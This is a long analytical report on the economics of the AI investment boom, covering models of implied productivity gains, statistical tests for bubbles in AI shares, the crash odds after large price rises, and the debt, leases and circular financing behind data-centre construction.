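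The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030, but its introduction puts the top figure at about 40. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the reason can be worked out from its equations. Companies cannot build data centres instantly, so in the model they close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. In 2030, after two further jumps, they would have about seven times their starting capital but want about 20 times their starting capital. AI output would then be about 14 times its starting level, which adds 40% to GDP. The 58% figure applies only once construction has caught up, some years later. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter dates growth of "over 50 percentage points" to the early 2030s, which fits this explanation.

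The abstract also reports that the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points. The premium rises that much, to 3.53%, only if AI becomes the whole economy. At the sizes AI might reach around 2030, the premium rises by 0.03 to 0.6 points.

Investors demand a higher average return on shares because shares pay most after a productivity jump, when people are already rich and value an extra dollar less. The safe interest rate also rises because people expect faster growth, but precautionary saving limits the increase. That increase is much smaller than the one Chow and colleagues predict from explosive growth.

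Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer the chance of further jumps after 2030. The S&P 500 pays dividends of about 1% of its price, and they assume that investors require a return of 8%. The constant-growth formula then implies that investors expect dividends to grow by 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a jump to 2.7 times the previous level produces roughly that growth. Because this step assumes that share prices are correct, the long-run forecasts cannot show whether prices are too high. It also leaves out share buybacks, another way companies pay their owners, and including them would lower the growth rate that investors must expect.

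### How a race could produce the same spending

The calculation shows what the companies must believe if they are investing sensibly, which Jessica Wachter acknowledges is a starting assumption. Managers may be too optimistic about AI, or each may be right about AI but too optimistic about their own company.

Suppose five equal companies each serve 20% of a market that will not grow. If each expects to win 54% of it, each wants 2.7 times its present capital. Together they build enough capacity to serve 270% of the market. An economist who applied the formula to their spending would infer a 2.7-fold jump in productivity, although none of the companies expects AI to become more productive.

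Wachter and Wachter discuss this possibility and repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the companies must expect a large jump even in this case. But the separate figures do not solve the problem, because each company's investment still depends on the market share it hopes to win. Oracle, for example, expects its cloud infrastructure revenue to grow from $18 billion in its 2026 financial year to $144 billion in 2030, and some of those sales could come at the expense of its rivals.

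Other errors would make the implied jump too small. A company with little competition may build less to keep prices high, so its spending would understate how productive it expects AI to be. The five companies' total also leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and specialised data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, which together may spend about $95 billion in 2026. The slides describe the implied jump as a lower bound if companies expect more than the minimum return, and as an upper bound on the true gain if managers are too optimistic.

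The 2.7 figure is therefore more useful as a break-even condition than as a forecast. An adviser who doubts the companies' judgement can still use it to work out how much they would have to earn.

### How an overvaluation could leave lasting capital

Even if investors are paying too much for AI companies, the equipment built during the boom may last. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which a temporary overvaluation permanently raises output. The model is illustrative, and Caballero did not fit it to data.

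Caballero argues that AI lowers interest rates by enriching wealthy people, who save much of any gain. Lower rates then make it worthwhile to maintain a larger stock of AI equipment, which enriches its owners further.

The economy is in a steady state, with no tendency for its capital to grow or shrink, when a unit of capital pays exactly what its owners require:

d(K) = q[δ + ρ/(1 + θqK)]

K is the amount of capital, and d(K) is what each unit pays per year. q is the price at which companies invest just enough to replace capital that wears out, δ is the rate of wear, ρ is the owners' impatience, and θ is how strongly they want to hold wealth. The right-hand side falls as K grows because richer owners accept a lower return.

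The left-hand side also falls, but in stages. At first, each extra machine adds less than the one before. Once AI can replace workers, new AI equipment supplies labour for the other machines, so the payment per unit of capital stays level. It falls again when AI reaches a limit, such as a shortage of data or electricity. The two sides can therefore be equal at three different amounts of capital. The numbers below follow from the values Caballero used to draw the charts in the June 2026 version, and the units of capital are arbitrary.

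| Steady state | Capital | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.15 | 3.0% |
| Middle | 1.28 | 2.9% |
| High | 1.51 | 2.6% |

The low and high states can last. The middle one is a threshold, because a small push in either direction moves the economy further from it. If θ were zero, owners would require the same return however rich they were, and there would normally be only one steady state.

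An economy that starts in the low state cannot reach the high one while investors price capital correctly. Prices would have to be high enough to encourage extra investment, but with so little capital installed, future payments would not justify them. If investors overestimate what capital earns, they can bid up its price enough for companies to build more and move the economy to the high state. Interest rates also rise during the boom because companies compete for funds, but they end up lower if the economy reaches the high state.

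The optimism fades as the extra returns fail to appear. Caballero models the mistaken belief x, the extra yearly return that investors expect, as

x(t) = x₀/(1 + h₀t)

where x₀ is the initial belief, h₀ is how quickly investors learn at the start and t is the time in years. If they start by expecting two extra percentage points and h₀ is 0.5, they still expect one point after two years and half a point after six. Meanwhile, each addition to the capital stock reduces the optimism needed to keep the boom going.

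In the example, capital has to grow by 11%, from 1.15 to 1.28, before the belief becomes too weak. If it reaches 1.28 in time, prices can fall back gradually while capital keeps growing towards 1.51. If investors learn too quickly, prices drop suddenly and capital shrinks back to 1.15. A fall in AI share prices alone would therefore not show which outcome was under way.

In the model, the owners who paid inflated prices bear the losses, and workers' wages never drop below their starting level, even if the boom fails. In the high state of the June example, wages are about 3% higher than at the start, although workers' share of income falls from 67% to 62%. These results depend heavily on the model's simplifications: there is no unemployment, workers own no shares, and there are no lenders who could fail when prices fall. In an economy with heavily indebted data-centre builders, a failed boom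 could do more harm.

### Whether profits and productivity are arriving

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require a return of 15% a year. If capital also loses 25% of its value each year to wear, each dollar of it must earn 40 cents a year after costs such as staff and electricity. The $2,160 billion of capital that the five companies may own at the end of 2027 would have to earn about $865 billion a year, compared with about $250 billion before the boom.

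AI revenue is growing quickly but is still well short of the extra $615 billion. In early 2026, Microsoft's AI business had revenue of $37 billion a year, 123% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would reach about $185 billion by early 2028. Peterson's starting figures for OpenAI and Anthropic were $24 billion and $47 billion. The three figures overlap, because AI developers pay cloud companies for computing power. They are also revenue, not profit, and leave out the money Meta and Alphabet earn when AI improves their advertising, which the companies do not report separately.

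Customers have promised to buy much more. By the spring of 2026, Microsoft had signed contracts for $627 billion of future sales, Oracle for $553 billion and Google Cloud for $460 billion. Some of these contracts are for ordinary cloud services, and some of the customers are AI developers that can pay only if they keep raising money.

Strong company profits in 2026 are weaker evidence that the spending will pay off than they seem, because sellers and buyers of equipment record the same purchase over different periods. When a cloud company buys a chip for $60,000, the chip maker records the whole sale at once. The buyer spreads the cost over the chip's expected life, recording only $10,000 in the first year if that life is six years. A building boom therefore raises total reported profits before anybody knows whether the chips will earn back their cost. If the building stopped, the chip maker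 would lose its sales immediately, while the buyer would keep recording costs for years.

There is less evidence of gains among the companies that use AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. A few of them could still be gaining a great deal, since this figure measures only how many companies benefit. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

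The moderate scenario would be hard to see in national figures, because it adds an average of only 0.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 2024 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom is visible in investment but not yet in productivity. Their slides suggest that this is because output responds in two steps. When productivity jumps, existing equipment immediately produces 1.93 times as much, and new equipment later raises output by a further factor of 1.39. But the first step is larger, and in the model the jump happened before 2024, so slow construction can explain only a small part of the missing gains. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the full increase should arrive by 2030.

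### How quickly chips lose their value

The profits that cloud companies report depend on how long they expect their servers to last. From 2020 onwards, they repeatedly lengthened their estimates.

| Company | Change in the assumed life of servers |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 4 to 6 years |
| Alphabet | From 4 to 6 years |
| Meta | From 4 to 5.5 years, in three steps |
| Amazon | From 3 to 6 years, in three steps, then back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |

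These extensions reduced the four companies' recorded costs by more than $10 billion a year. Amazon partly reversed its extension because AI technology was developing faster, and took a $920 million charge for equipment it retired early. By some estimates, heavily used AI chips have a useful life of only two to three years.

The assumed useful life of equipment affects profits more as spending grows. If two thirds of the $755 billion for 2026 goes on computing equipment, annual depreciation on that equipment is about $84 billion over six years, $126 billion over four years or $168 billion over three. An analyst who compares the profits of two cloud companies should therefore check that both assume the same useful life.

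Fast depreciation also limits what a bust would leave behind. Wachter and Wachter regard American railroads as the closest precedent, because the network grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916 and only then began to shrink. But track and optical fibre can stay useful for decades, while AI equipment that loses 25% of its value a year keeps only 32% after four years. If the five companies stopped investing at the end of 2027, their capital would be worth about $680 billion four years later, close to the $620 billion they had before the boom.

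Buildings and power connections last longer than computing equipment. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whose estimates Wachter and Wachter use as an alternative, attributes about a third of a data centre's cost to them. If they lose 5% of their value a year and the computing equipment loses 20%, the whole data centre keeps about 54% of its value after four years, and half of that is in the buildings and power connections. A chip can also lose most of its value just because a better one has appeared, so a buyer after a bust might get working chips cheaply.

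The lasting benefit in Caballero's model is therefore harder to achieve with chips than his example suggests, because the example assumes that capital depreciates by only 5% a year. With faster depreciation, companies would have to keep spending heavily after share prices fell just to maintain what they had built. They would do so only if customers were by then paying enough to cover replacement costs.

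## Statistical tests for a bubble in AI shares

Most arguments that AI shares are too expensive rely on a disputed forecast of profits. Economists have also developed tests that need only past prices and look for explosive growth, in which a price rises faster the higher it gets. Other researchers have counted how often very large price rises ended in a crash.

### How a test detects explosive prices

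The tests are based on a theory of how a bubble must grow. Suppose a share is worth 100 and sells for 110. Buyers who know this will pay the extra 10 only if they expect to resell the share at a profit. If they require a return of 8% a year, they must expect the extra part to grow by 8% a year. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the bubble bursts and the extra part vanishes, it must grow by 35% in every year it survives, because 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08. Fundamental value normally grows more slowly, so a bubble makes the share price grow faster and faster.

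To look for this pattern, researchers estimate how each day's price depends on the previous day's:

x(t) = μ + δx(t−1) + error

Here x(t) is the price on day t, and μ and δ are the numbers that fit the data best. If δ is 1, the price follows a random walk, and its expected daily change is the same at 50 as at 500. If δ is above 1, growth is explosive. For example, with δ at 1.01 and μ at zero, a price of 100 is expected to rise by 1 the next day and a price of 200 by 2.

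Even a random walk rarely gives an estimate of exactly 1, so researchers need a threshold. One common statistic is n(δ − 1), where δ is the estimate and n is the number of days. An estimate of 1.002 over 1,000 days gives a statistic of 2. Researchers simulate many random walks to see how high the statistic gets by chance, and treat a higher value as a sign of explosive growth.

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011) repeated the test over expanding windows to date an episode. The first window might cover 200 days, the next 201, and so on. The episode starts when the statistic rises above the threshold and ends when it falls back below. A crash that stays in the window can hide a later boom, so Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) varied the first day of the window as well as the last. Central banks now use this version to monitor markets, according to *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen,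 Chen and colleagues, 2026). For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies it to house prices.

The 2011 method dates the Nasdaq's explosive growth from June 1995 to September 2000. Its signal came almost five years before the peak. Even at its low in October 2002, the index was higher than in June 1995, so an investor who sold at the signal and waited for the crash could not have bought back at a lower price.

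### False alarms when volatility changes

The usual thresholds come from simulated prices whose daily swings stay the same size, but real share prices have calm and turbulent periods. A random walk that moves by about 1% a day typically ends a year about 16% from its start, or 47% if the daily moves grow to 3%. If the price happens to rise in a turbulent year that follows a calm one, it seems to accelerate even though it is still a random walk.

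In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) adapted the test to allow for changing volatility. They simulated random walks with persistent swings in volatility and set the starting threshold at roughly the level that one in ten of these walks exceeds. For 1,000 days, this threshold is 0.69, compared with about 0.02 in the 2011 study. The higher threshold therefore accounts for much of the difference in results. They also require the statistic to stay above the threshold for two months, to exclude brief spikes.

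Their rule for dating the end of an episode is less well supported. They argue that a share coming out of an explosive phase needs a separate threshold, and they chose 3.45 for samples of 1,000 days. But the thresholds in their simulations varied widely, from −0.99 for 550 days to 4.61 for 900. For the shorter samples, the chosen threshold is far above the simulated one, so the test may date the end of an episode too early.

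Sarkar and Wells applied the test to twelve large companies. The first two result columns below cover 2022 to 2026, and the last column gives their dates for any episode.

| Company | Older test | Test for changing volatility | Dated episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Explosive | Explosive | January to August 2024 |
| Alphabet | Explosive | Explosive | From October 2025 |
| TSMC (chip manufacturer) | Explosive | Explosive | From September 2025 |
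| Micron (memory chips) | Explosive | Explosive | From October 2025 |
| Broadcom (chips) | Explosive | Explosive | Brief |
| Palantir (software) | Explosive | Explosive | Brief |
| ASML (chip-making machines) | Explosive | Not explosive | Brief |
| Meta | Explosive | Not explosive | Brief |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | Explosive | Not explosive | None lasting |
| Tesla | Not explosive | Not explosive | June 2020 to March 2021 |

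The episodes at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron were ongoing when the data ended in 2026. The older test finds explosive growth at eleven of the twelve companies, and at ten of eleven even in 2018 to 2020, which Sarkar and Wells consider implausible.

Sarkar and Wells's results are less certain than the table suggests. One random walk in ten exceeds the threshold, so about one of the twelve companies would look explosive by chance at any given time. Six looked explosive, but AI shares tend to move together, so the six results are not independent evidence. Of their 95% confidence intervals for δ, only Micron's lay entirely above 1. The dates are also approximate. Their charts show Nvidia's episode lasting from January to August 2024, while their discussion gives November 2023 to September 2024.

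A negative result is also weak evidence against a bubble. In simulations of a bubble that began halfway through the sample and lasted for 15% of it, the new test detected the start 64% of the time and the older test 53%.

### Explosive prices and explosive profits

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the same shares. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) applied the 2015 version of the test to the Nasdaq and the seven largest technology companies from January 2017 to January 2025, allowing for market-wide and industry movements. They found speculative bubbles in the index and all seven shares, though Apple alone had none from December 2022 onwards. In a later article, *From Innovation to Speculation*, they again report exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

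Chen and colleagues object that a successful technology can produce the same pattern without a bubble. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit of 100 due in ten years is worth 39 today and will be worth 62 in five years, even if nobody's expectations change. Its value grows 10% a year, the same rate at which a bubble would have to grow. When a new technology promises much higher profits for a limited period, a correctly priced share can therefore look explosive.

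One study simulated markets in which a technology temporarily raised dividend growth and prices always equalled fundamental value. A bubble test that should give a false alarm in 5% of samples gave one in 93% when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues estimated how prices had moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents before the suspected bubble. They subtracted the part of the price that these measures explained and tested the rest. For the internet boom, the standard test had given signals in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. The adjustment removed the 1996 signal and left an episode from December 1999 to March 2000, much closer to the peak. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, no explosive growth remained in the index after the adjustment.

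This absence of a signal doesn't rule out a bubble. High share prices encourage companies to build data centres and file patents, so subtracting the effect of investment can also remove part of a bubble. A signal that remains after the adjustment is therefore stronger evidence for a bubble than a missing signal is against one. The method also assumes that the relationship between technology and prices stays constant, which the researchers' own tests reject for both booms.

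The results of the three approaches for the AI period differ for almost every share.

| Share or index | 2015 test, December 2022 to January 2025 | Test for changing volatility, 2022 to 2026 | Test after subtracting technology, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Explosive | Not explosive | Not explosive |
| Nvidia, Alphabet | Explosive | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Explosive | Not explosive | Not explosive |
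| Tesla | Explosive | Not explosive | Explosive |
| Apple | Not explosive | Not explosive | Explosive |

The tests cover different periods, which may explain part of their disagreement. The rest is another case of the joint-hypothesis problem, because the tests use different definitions of normal: steady volatility, changing volatility, or growth in line with technology.

Sarkar and Wells regard Nvidia's episode of explosive price growth as the best confirmation of their method, because it began around a strong earnings report and faded when analysts began raising their forecasts more slowly. But a price that follows earnings news this closely may simply reflect higher earnings. The episode also did not end in a crash, since the share reached about $147 in November 2024, after the explosive growth had ended. At Micron, the clearest case in the test, analysts raised their forecasts of 2026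 earnings by 78% after the company's own guidance, according to *What's the current stock market bubble*, a forum post whose author favours the share.

### Combining several methods

Wang and Chen want several kinds of evidence to agree before anyone calls a bubble. In their five-step method, an analyst would first establish how much of a company's business depends on AI, then estimate its fundamental value, test its price for explosive growth, measure hype and share sales, and check whether its investment can pay for itself. The explosive-growth test would cover both the price and the gap between price and estimated value, so that rising profits alone are less likely to trigger it.

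One of their price tests is designed to estimate when a boom will become unstable. It fits the following curve to the logarithm of the price:

log p(t) = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

T is the critical time, when the risk of a crash is high, but even in theory the crash need not happen then. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the curve gets steeper as time approaches T, and the cosine adds increasingly frequent swings. The analyst must estimate seven numbers from one price history, and the result can change with the choice of sample.

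Wang and Chen sort the results into four classes. In a "buildout", plausible cash flows support heavy investment. In a "boom", growth is rapid and uncertain, but fundamentals also improve. "Bubble risk" means prices are rising faster than fundamentals, with strong hype and little evidence that investment will pay. A "fragile bubble" also has explosive prices, worsening finances and dependence on new funding.

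They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and think the prices of established chip makers and cloud companies are better supported. Their conclusion is a judgement based on other people's evidence, as they ran none of the tests themselves.

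Sarkar and Wells found most of their bubble signals among chip companies, whereas Wang and Chen consider the part of the market that includes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic most vulnerable. This doesn't refute Wang and Chen's view, because a test of daily prices cannot cover such companies while they are private, so investors lack such a test for them.

### How often large price rises ended in a crash

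Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested whether such declines are predictable. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of these, 21 ended in a crash, which they define as a fall of at least 40% from some point in the next two years.

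The table shows what happened at other thresholds. The first column is the minimum rise over two years, both in total and relative to the market. The last column is the average return in the two years after the American cases, minus the market's return.

| Rise | American cases | Crashed | Foreign cases | Crashed | Later return relative to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% | +3% |
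| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% | −10% |

For comparison, an American industry crashed in 14% of all two-year periods, and a foreign one in 24%. A crash is much more likely after a very large rise. But Fama is right that a rise does not predict a poor average return, at least for thresholds up to 100%. Of the 40 American cases, the 21 that crashed returned an average of −42% over the next two years, and the other 19 returned 46%. The negative averages at higher thresholds come from few cases and could be due to chance.

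On average, prices in the 21 crashes peaked six months after the signal, 30% above their level at the time of the signal. Someone who sold computer-hardware shares when they first met the criteria in March 1999 missed a further rise of 113% over 17 months, but two years after the sale the shares were 32% below the selling price. Precious-metal shares met the criteria in December 1979, more than doubled and then crashed, but two years after the signal they were 9% higher than when they met the criteria. Software shares met the criteria in August 1978 and rose another 128% in two years without crashing. *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, a newsletter article, describes a similar timing problem in research by Stolborg and Greenwood on individual shares, whose prices can stay near their peak for some time.

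Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that separated the crashes from the other cases. Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, younger companies' shares had risen faster than older ones', the price rise had accelerated, and the whole market was expensive relative to past earnings. In industries that crashed, an average of 34% of companies had issued new shares in the year before the signal, compared with 22% in the others. Heavy trading did not help to distinguish the two groups, and neither did sales growth, which was high in both. Strong sales at AI companies are a reason to expect higher profits, but strong sales growth did not make a crash less likely in the American data.

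The odds are less precise than they look, because the 21 crashes represent far fewer than 21 independent episodes. Four belonged to the boom of the late 1920s and four to the internet boom. The foreign cases help, but many of them also come from worldwide booms.

An adviser can use these odds without knowing the date of a crash. Suppose a household has 30% of its wealth in an industry that has just passed the 100% threshold. The industry has about an even chance of crashing within two years. In the average American crash, prices fell by 60% from their peak. If prices rose another 30% before falling that much, they would end up 48% below their level when the industry passed the threshold, and the household would have lost about 14% of its original wealth. Whether it can bear that loss depends on when it needs the money.

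### The signals of 2025 and the fall of autumn 2026

Sarkar and Wells published their results in May 2026, several months before AI shares fell in the autumn, whereas researchers dated the internet boom in hindsight. They had found explosive growth at four of the five chip companies in their sample, and in November chip shares fell more than software shares. But chip shares had also risen much more, so investors could have expected larger swings without any test. The Nasdaq fell too, although the test had found nothing explosive in it. An index can fall for many reasons, so this does not show that the test missed a bubble.

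Selling on the signals would have been expensive. The episodes at TSMC and Micron began in September and October 2025. The Philadelphia semiconductor index then gained 87.5% between the start of 2026 and early October. It would have had to fall 47% to return to its January level, and the autumn fall was much smaller. At the end of November, an investor who had sold a broad holding of chip shares in January was still worse off than one who had kept it.

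The fall doesn't show whether the signals were right, since prices may fall further or recover. Under Greenwood and colleagues' definition, if an industry first passed the 100% threshold in October 2026, a crash would have to happen by October 2028 to count.

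## The debt and contracts that pay for the data centres

Tests of share prices leave out the borrowing behind the data centres. Until 2026, the largest cloud companies paid for most of their construction with cash from their existing businesses. They have since begun to borrow heavily. They have also signed long-term contracts that help other companies borrow to build data centres for them.

### From company cash to borrowed money

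Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. A company that takes in 100 and invests 60 has 40 left for dividends, share buybacks and debt repayments. If it invests 95, it has only 5 left and must borrow to expand further.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis examined ten large American technology companies from 2018 to early 2026. *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that investment by the companies building data centres now nearly equals their operating cash flow, which leaves them almost no free cash flow. Chipmakers still paid for their own expansion from their earnings.

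In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted a shift from cash to debt, with private credit growing quickly. By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) described a rising share of AI investment as financed by long-term debt and complex arrangements outside company balance sheets.

Central banks have counted the debt in several ways. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) gives the Bank of England's figure, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve's figures. "Advanced computing" is the Fed's term for AI and similar uses.

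| What the central bank counted | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England: AI-related debt issued worldwide | 2026, to early September | About $450 billion |
| Fed: debt issued for advanced computing | 2023 | $130 billion |
| Fed: debt issued for advanced computing | 2026, to October | More than $680 billion |
| Fed: outstanding public-market debt for advanced computing | October 2026 | More than $1.1 trillion |

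The Bank of England's count was already more than double its total for 2025. The two counts for 2026 probably use different definitions, because otherwise companies would have issued about $230 billion of debt between early September and October, half as much as in the previous eight months. Neither central bank has a complete figure for private credit, because many of those loans are not public.

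Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds (those with a low risk of default) that American non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. A fund that bought the same percentage of every such bond issue in 2026 would have put almost a third of its money into advanced computing, perhaps without intending to bet on AI.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

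A company can get a data centre without recording most of the debt. For example, Meta will use Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, but a joint venture owns it. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026).

The venture borrowed most of the money by selling bonds to investors led by PIMCO. The bonds run for about 24 years. They had an A+ credit rating and yielded 6.58%, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

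Meta will rent the whole campus once it is ready, and the venture will use the rent to pay the bondholders. But when Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it committed to an initial lease of only four years, with options to extend. Few investors would lend for 24 years backed only by a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the venture the difference, subject to certain conditions.

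Suppose the venture borrows the full $27 billion, pays only interest during four years of construction and then repays the debt in 20 equal yearly payments. Each payment would be about $2.5 billion. The venture would still owe about $24 billion when Meta's first lease ended, and about $8 billion when the guarantee ended 12 years later.

The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet for three reasons. The venture is the borrower, and Meta treats it as a company it does not control. American accounting rules do not require a company to record a lease until it can use the building, and even then Meta would record only the rent for the years it is reasonably certain to stay. Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes this judgement from Meta's filing.

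The table shows who would lose if Meta left after four years, assuming that the venture owes $24 billion and that Meta has guaranteed a value of $24 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Value of the campus | Meta pays under the guarantee | Bondholders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 24 | 6 (Blue Owl's funds 4.8, Meta 1.2) |
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
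| 12, but Meta cannot pay | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The owners lose their stake first. Meta then bears the rest of the loss, so during the guarantee period the bondholders depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay. After the guarantee ends, they depend on the value of the campus and on Meta's willingness to keep renting it. Meta is most likely to leave when demand for AI is weak, which is also when another tenant would be hardest to find.

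The BIS describes the same structure at other cloud companies: a minority stake, a long lease or a promise to buy computing capacity, and sometimes a guarantee. Its paper *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing".

### Leases, purchase contracts and guarantees

Three kinds of contract account for most of the promises outside company balance sheets.

A lease that has not started is a binding promise to rent a building still under construction. The developer can use the signed lease to borrow against the future rent. A developer with weak credit can borrow more cheaply if its tenant is Microsoft or Meta.

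A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it uses less. Suppose a cloud company agrees to buy $10 billion of electricity and computing capacity a year for five years. If it needs only $6 billion a year, it still pays $10 billion, and over the five years it wastes $20 billion unless it can resell what it doesn't need.

A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will still be worth at least a set amount at a later date. Chipmakers also give these guarantees on their chips. Suppose an AI developer borrows $7 billion towards the cost of $10 billion of chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that the chips will be worth at least $4 billion after three years. If the developer defaults at that point and the chips sell for only $2.5 billion, the chipmaker pays the lender the remaining $1.5 billion. If weak demand caused the low price, the chipmaker would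 have to make this payment while also selling fewer new chips.

### The Fed's $3 trillion and the ECB's $4 trillion

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve and the ECB each published a total for these commitments. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that none of the Fed's five previous financial stability reports had a section on data-centre borrowing.

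| | Federal Reserve | ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than $3 trillion | More than $4 trillion |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic |
| Date of the data | Second quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Contents | More than $1 trillion of leases not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Off-balance-sheet commitments estimated from company filings |

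The ECB's total is larger partly because it includes Anthropic, which buys computing power from several of the other companies. The two central banks also used different methods, so subtracting the Fed's total from the ECB's would not give Anthropic's commitments.

The seven companies in the Fed's sample had about $800 billion of ordinary debt. Their commitments look almost four times as large, but the Fed warns against comparing the two figures because it did not discount the future payments included in the commitments. If $3 trillion fell due in equal amounts over 15 years, it would be worth about $2.1 trillion today at a discount rate of 5%.

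A commitment also differs from a debt because the company gets something when it pays, whereas a borrower is repaying cash it has already received. If a company has promised to buy $10 billion of chips and they are worth only $6 billion to it when they arrive, it loses $4 billion. The totals are therefore the most the companies could have to pay, and their losses would normally be much smaller.

Cape Fear Advisors, which publishes a newsletter on AI and markets, recalculated the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

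| Type of commitment | Amount | Largest example |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Most of the total is the companies' own rent and orders, and only about 4% is guarantees for others. Some of it may have little to do with AI, since Alphabet's $707 billion covers content as well as equipment and energy. The total can also count one project more than once. At Hyperion, for example, it includes both Meta's rent and its guarantee of the value of the same buildings.

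These points make the headline figures less alarming, but they don't remove the risk. The $3 trillion leaves out the debts of the developers and AI companies that depend on the seven, and it is growing quickly. In August, after the date of the Fed's data, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at a single campus in Ohio, which would almost double the guarantees in the table.

### Chipmakers that fund their customers

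In circular financing, a company funds purchases of its own products. For example, if a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab and the lab spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's reported sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has bought anything.

If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker reports a profit of $6 billion. It has its $10 billion back, but it has spent $4 billion making the chips and has only the lab's shares in return. If the lab later fails, the chipmaker writes off the $10 billion of shares, which turns the $6 billion profit into an overall loss of $4 billion, the cost of making the chips.

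The effect on the chipmaker's share price can be much larger. If investors mistook the sale for lasting demand and valued the company at 30 times its earnings, the sale would add $180 billion to its market value, ignoring tax. The company would lose that added value once it stopped funding the lab.

Lichtenberg quotes the ECB's judgement that such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of both the chipmaker and the company that buys the chips. He also reports that changes in the value of Anthropic shares appear in the profits of Alphabet and Amazon, which own stakes in the company and sell it computing power. If the lab's valuation rose by $100 billion, an owner with a 10% stake would report a gain of $10 billion without receiving any cash. A high valuation in one funding round can therefore raise the reported profits of the companies that invest in the next round and supply the lab's computing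 power.

Supplier finance is often harmless. Aircraft makers help airlines buy planes, and car makers lend to drivers, because the seller understands the product and can resell it if the buyer defaults. A supplier-financed deal is ordinary credit if the customer can repay from sales to third parties and would probably have bought the product anyway. Funding from independent lenders or investors on similar terms is another good sign.

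The same test applies to an AI lab. If the lab in the example also spends $30 billion of revenue from its own customers on chips, the chipmaker has funded only a quarter of the lab's purchases. If the lab has no other money, the chipmaker has funded every purchase, and the orders will stop when the funding does. Telecoms equipment makers learned this after 2000, when new carriers that had borrowed from them to buy equipment went bankrupt.

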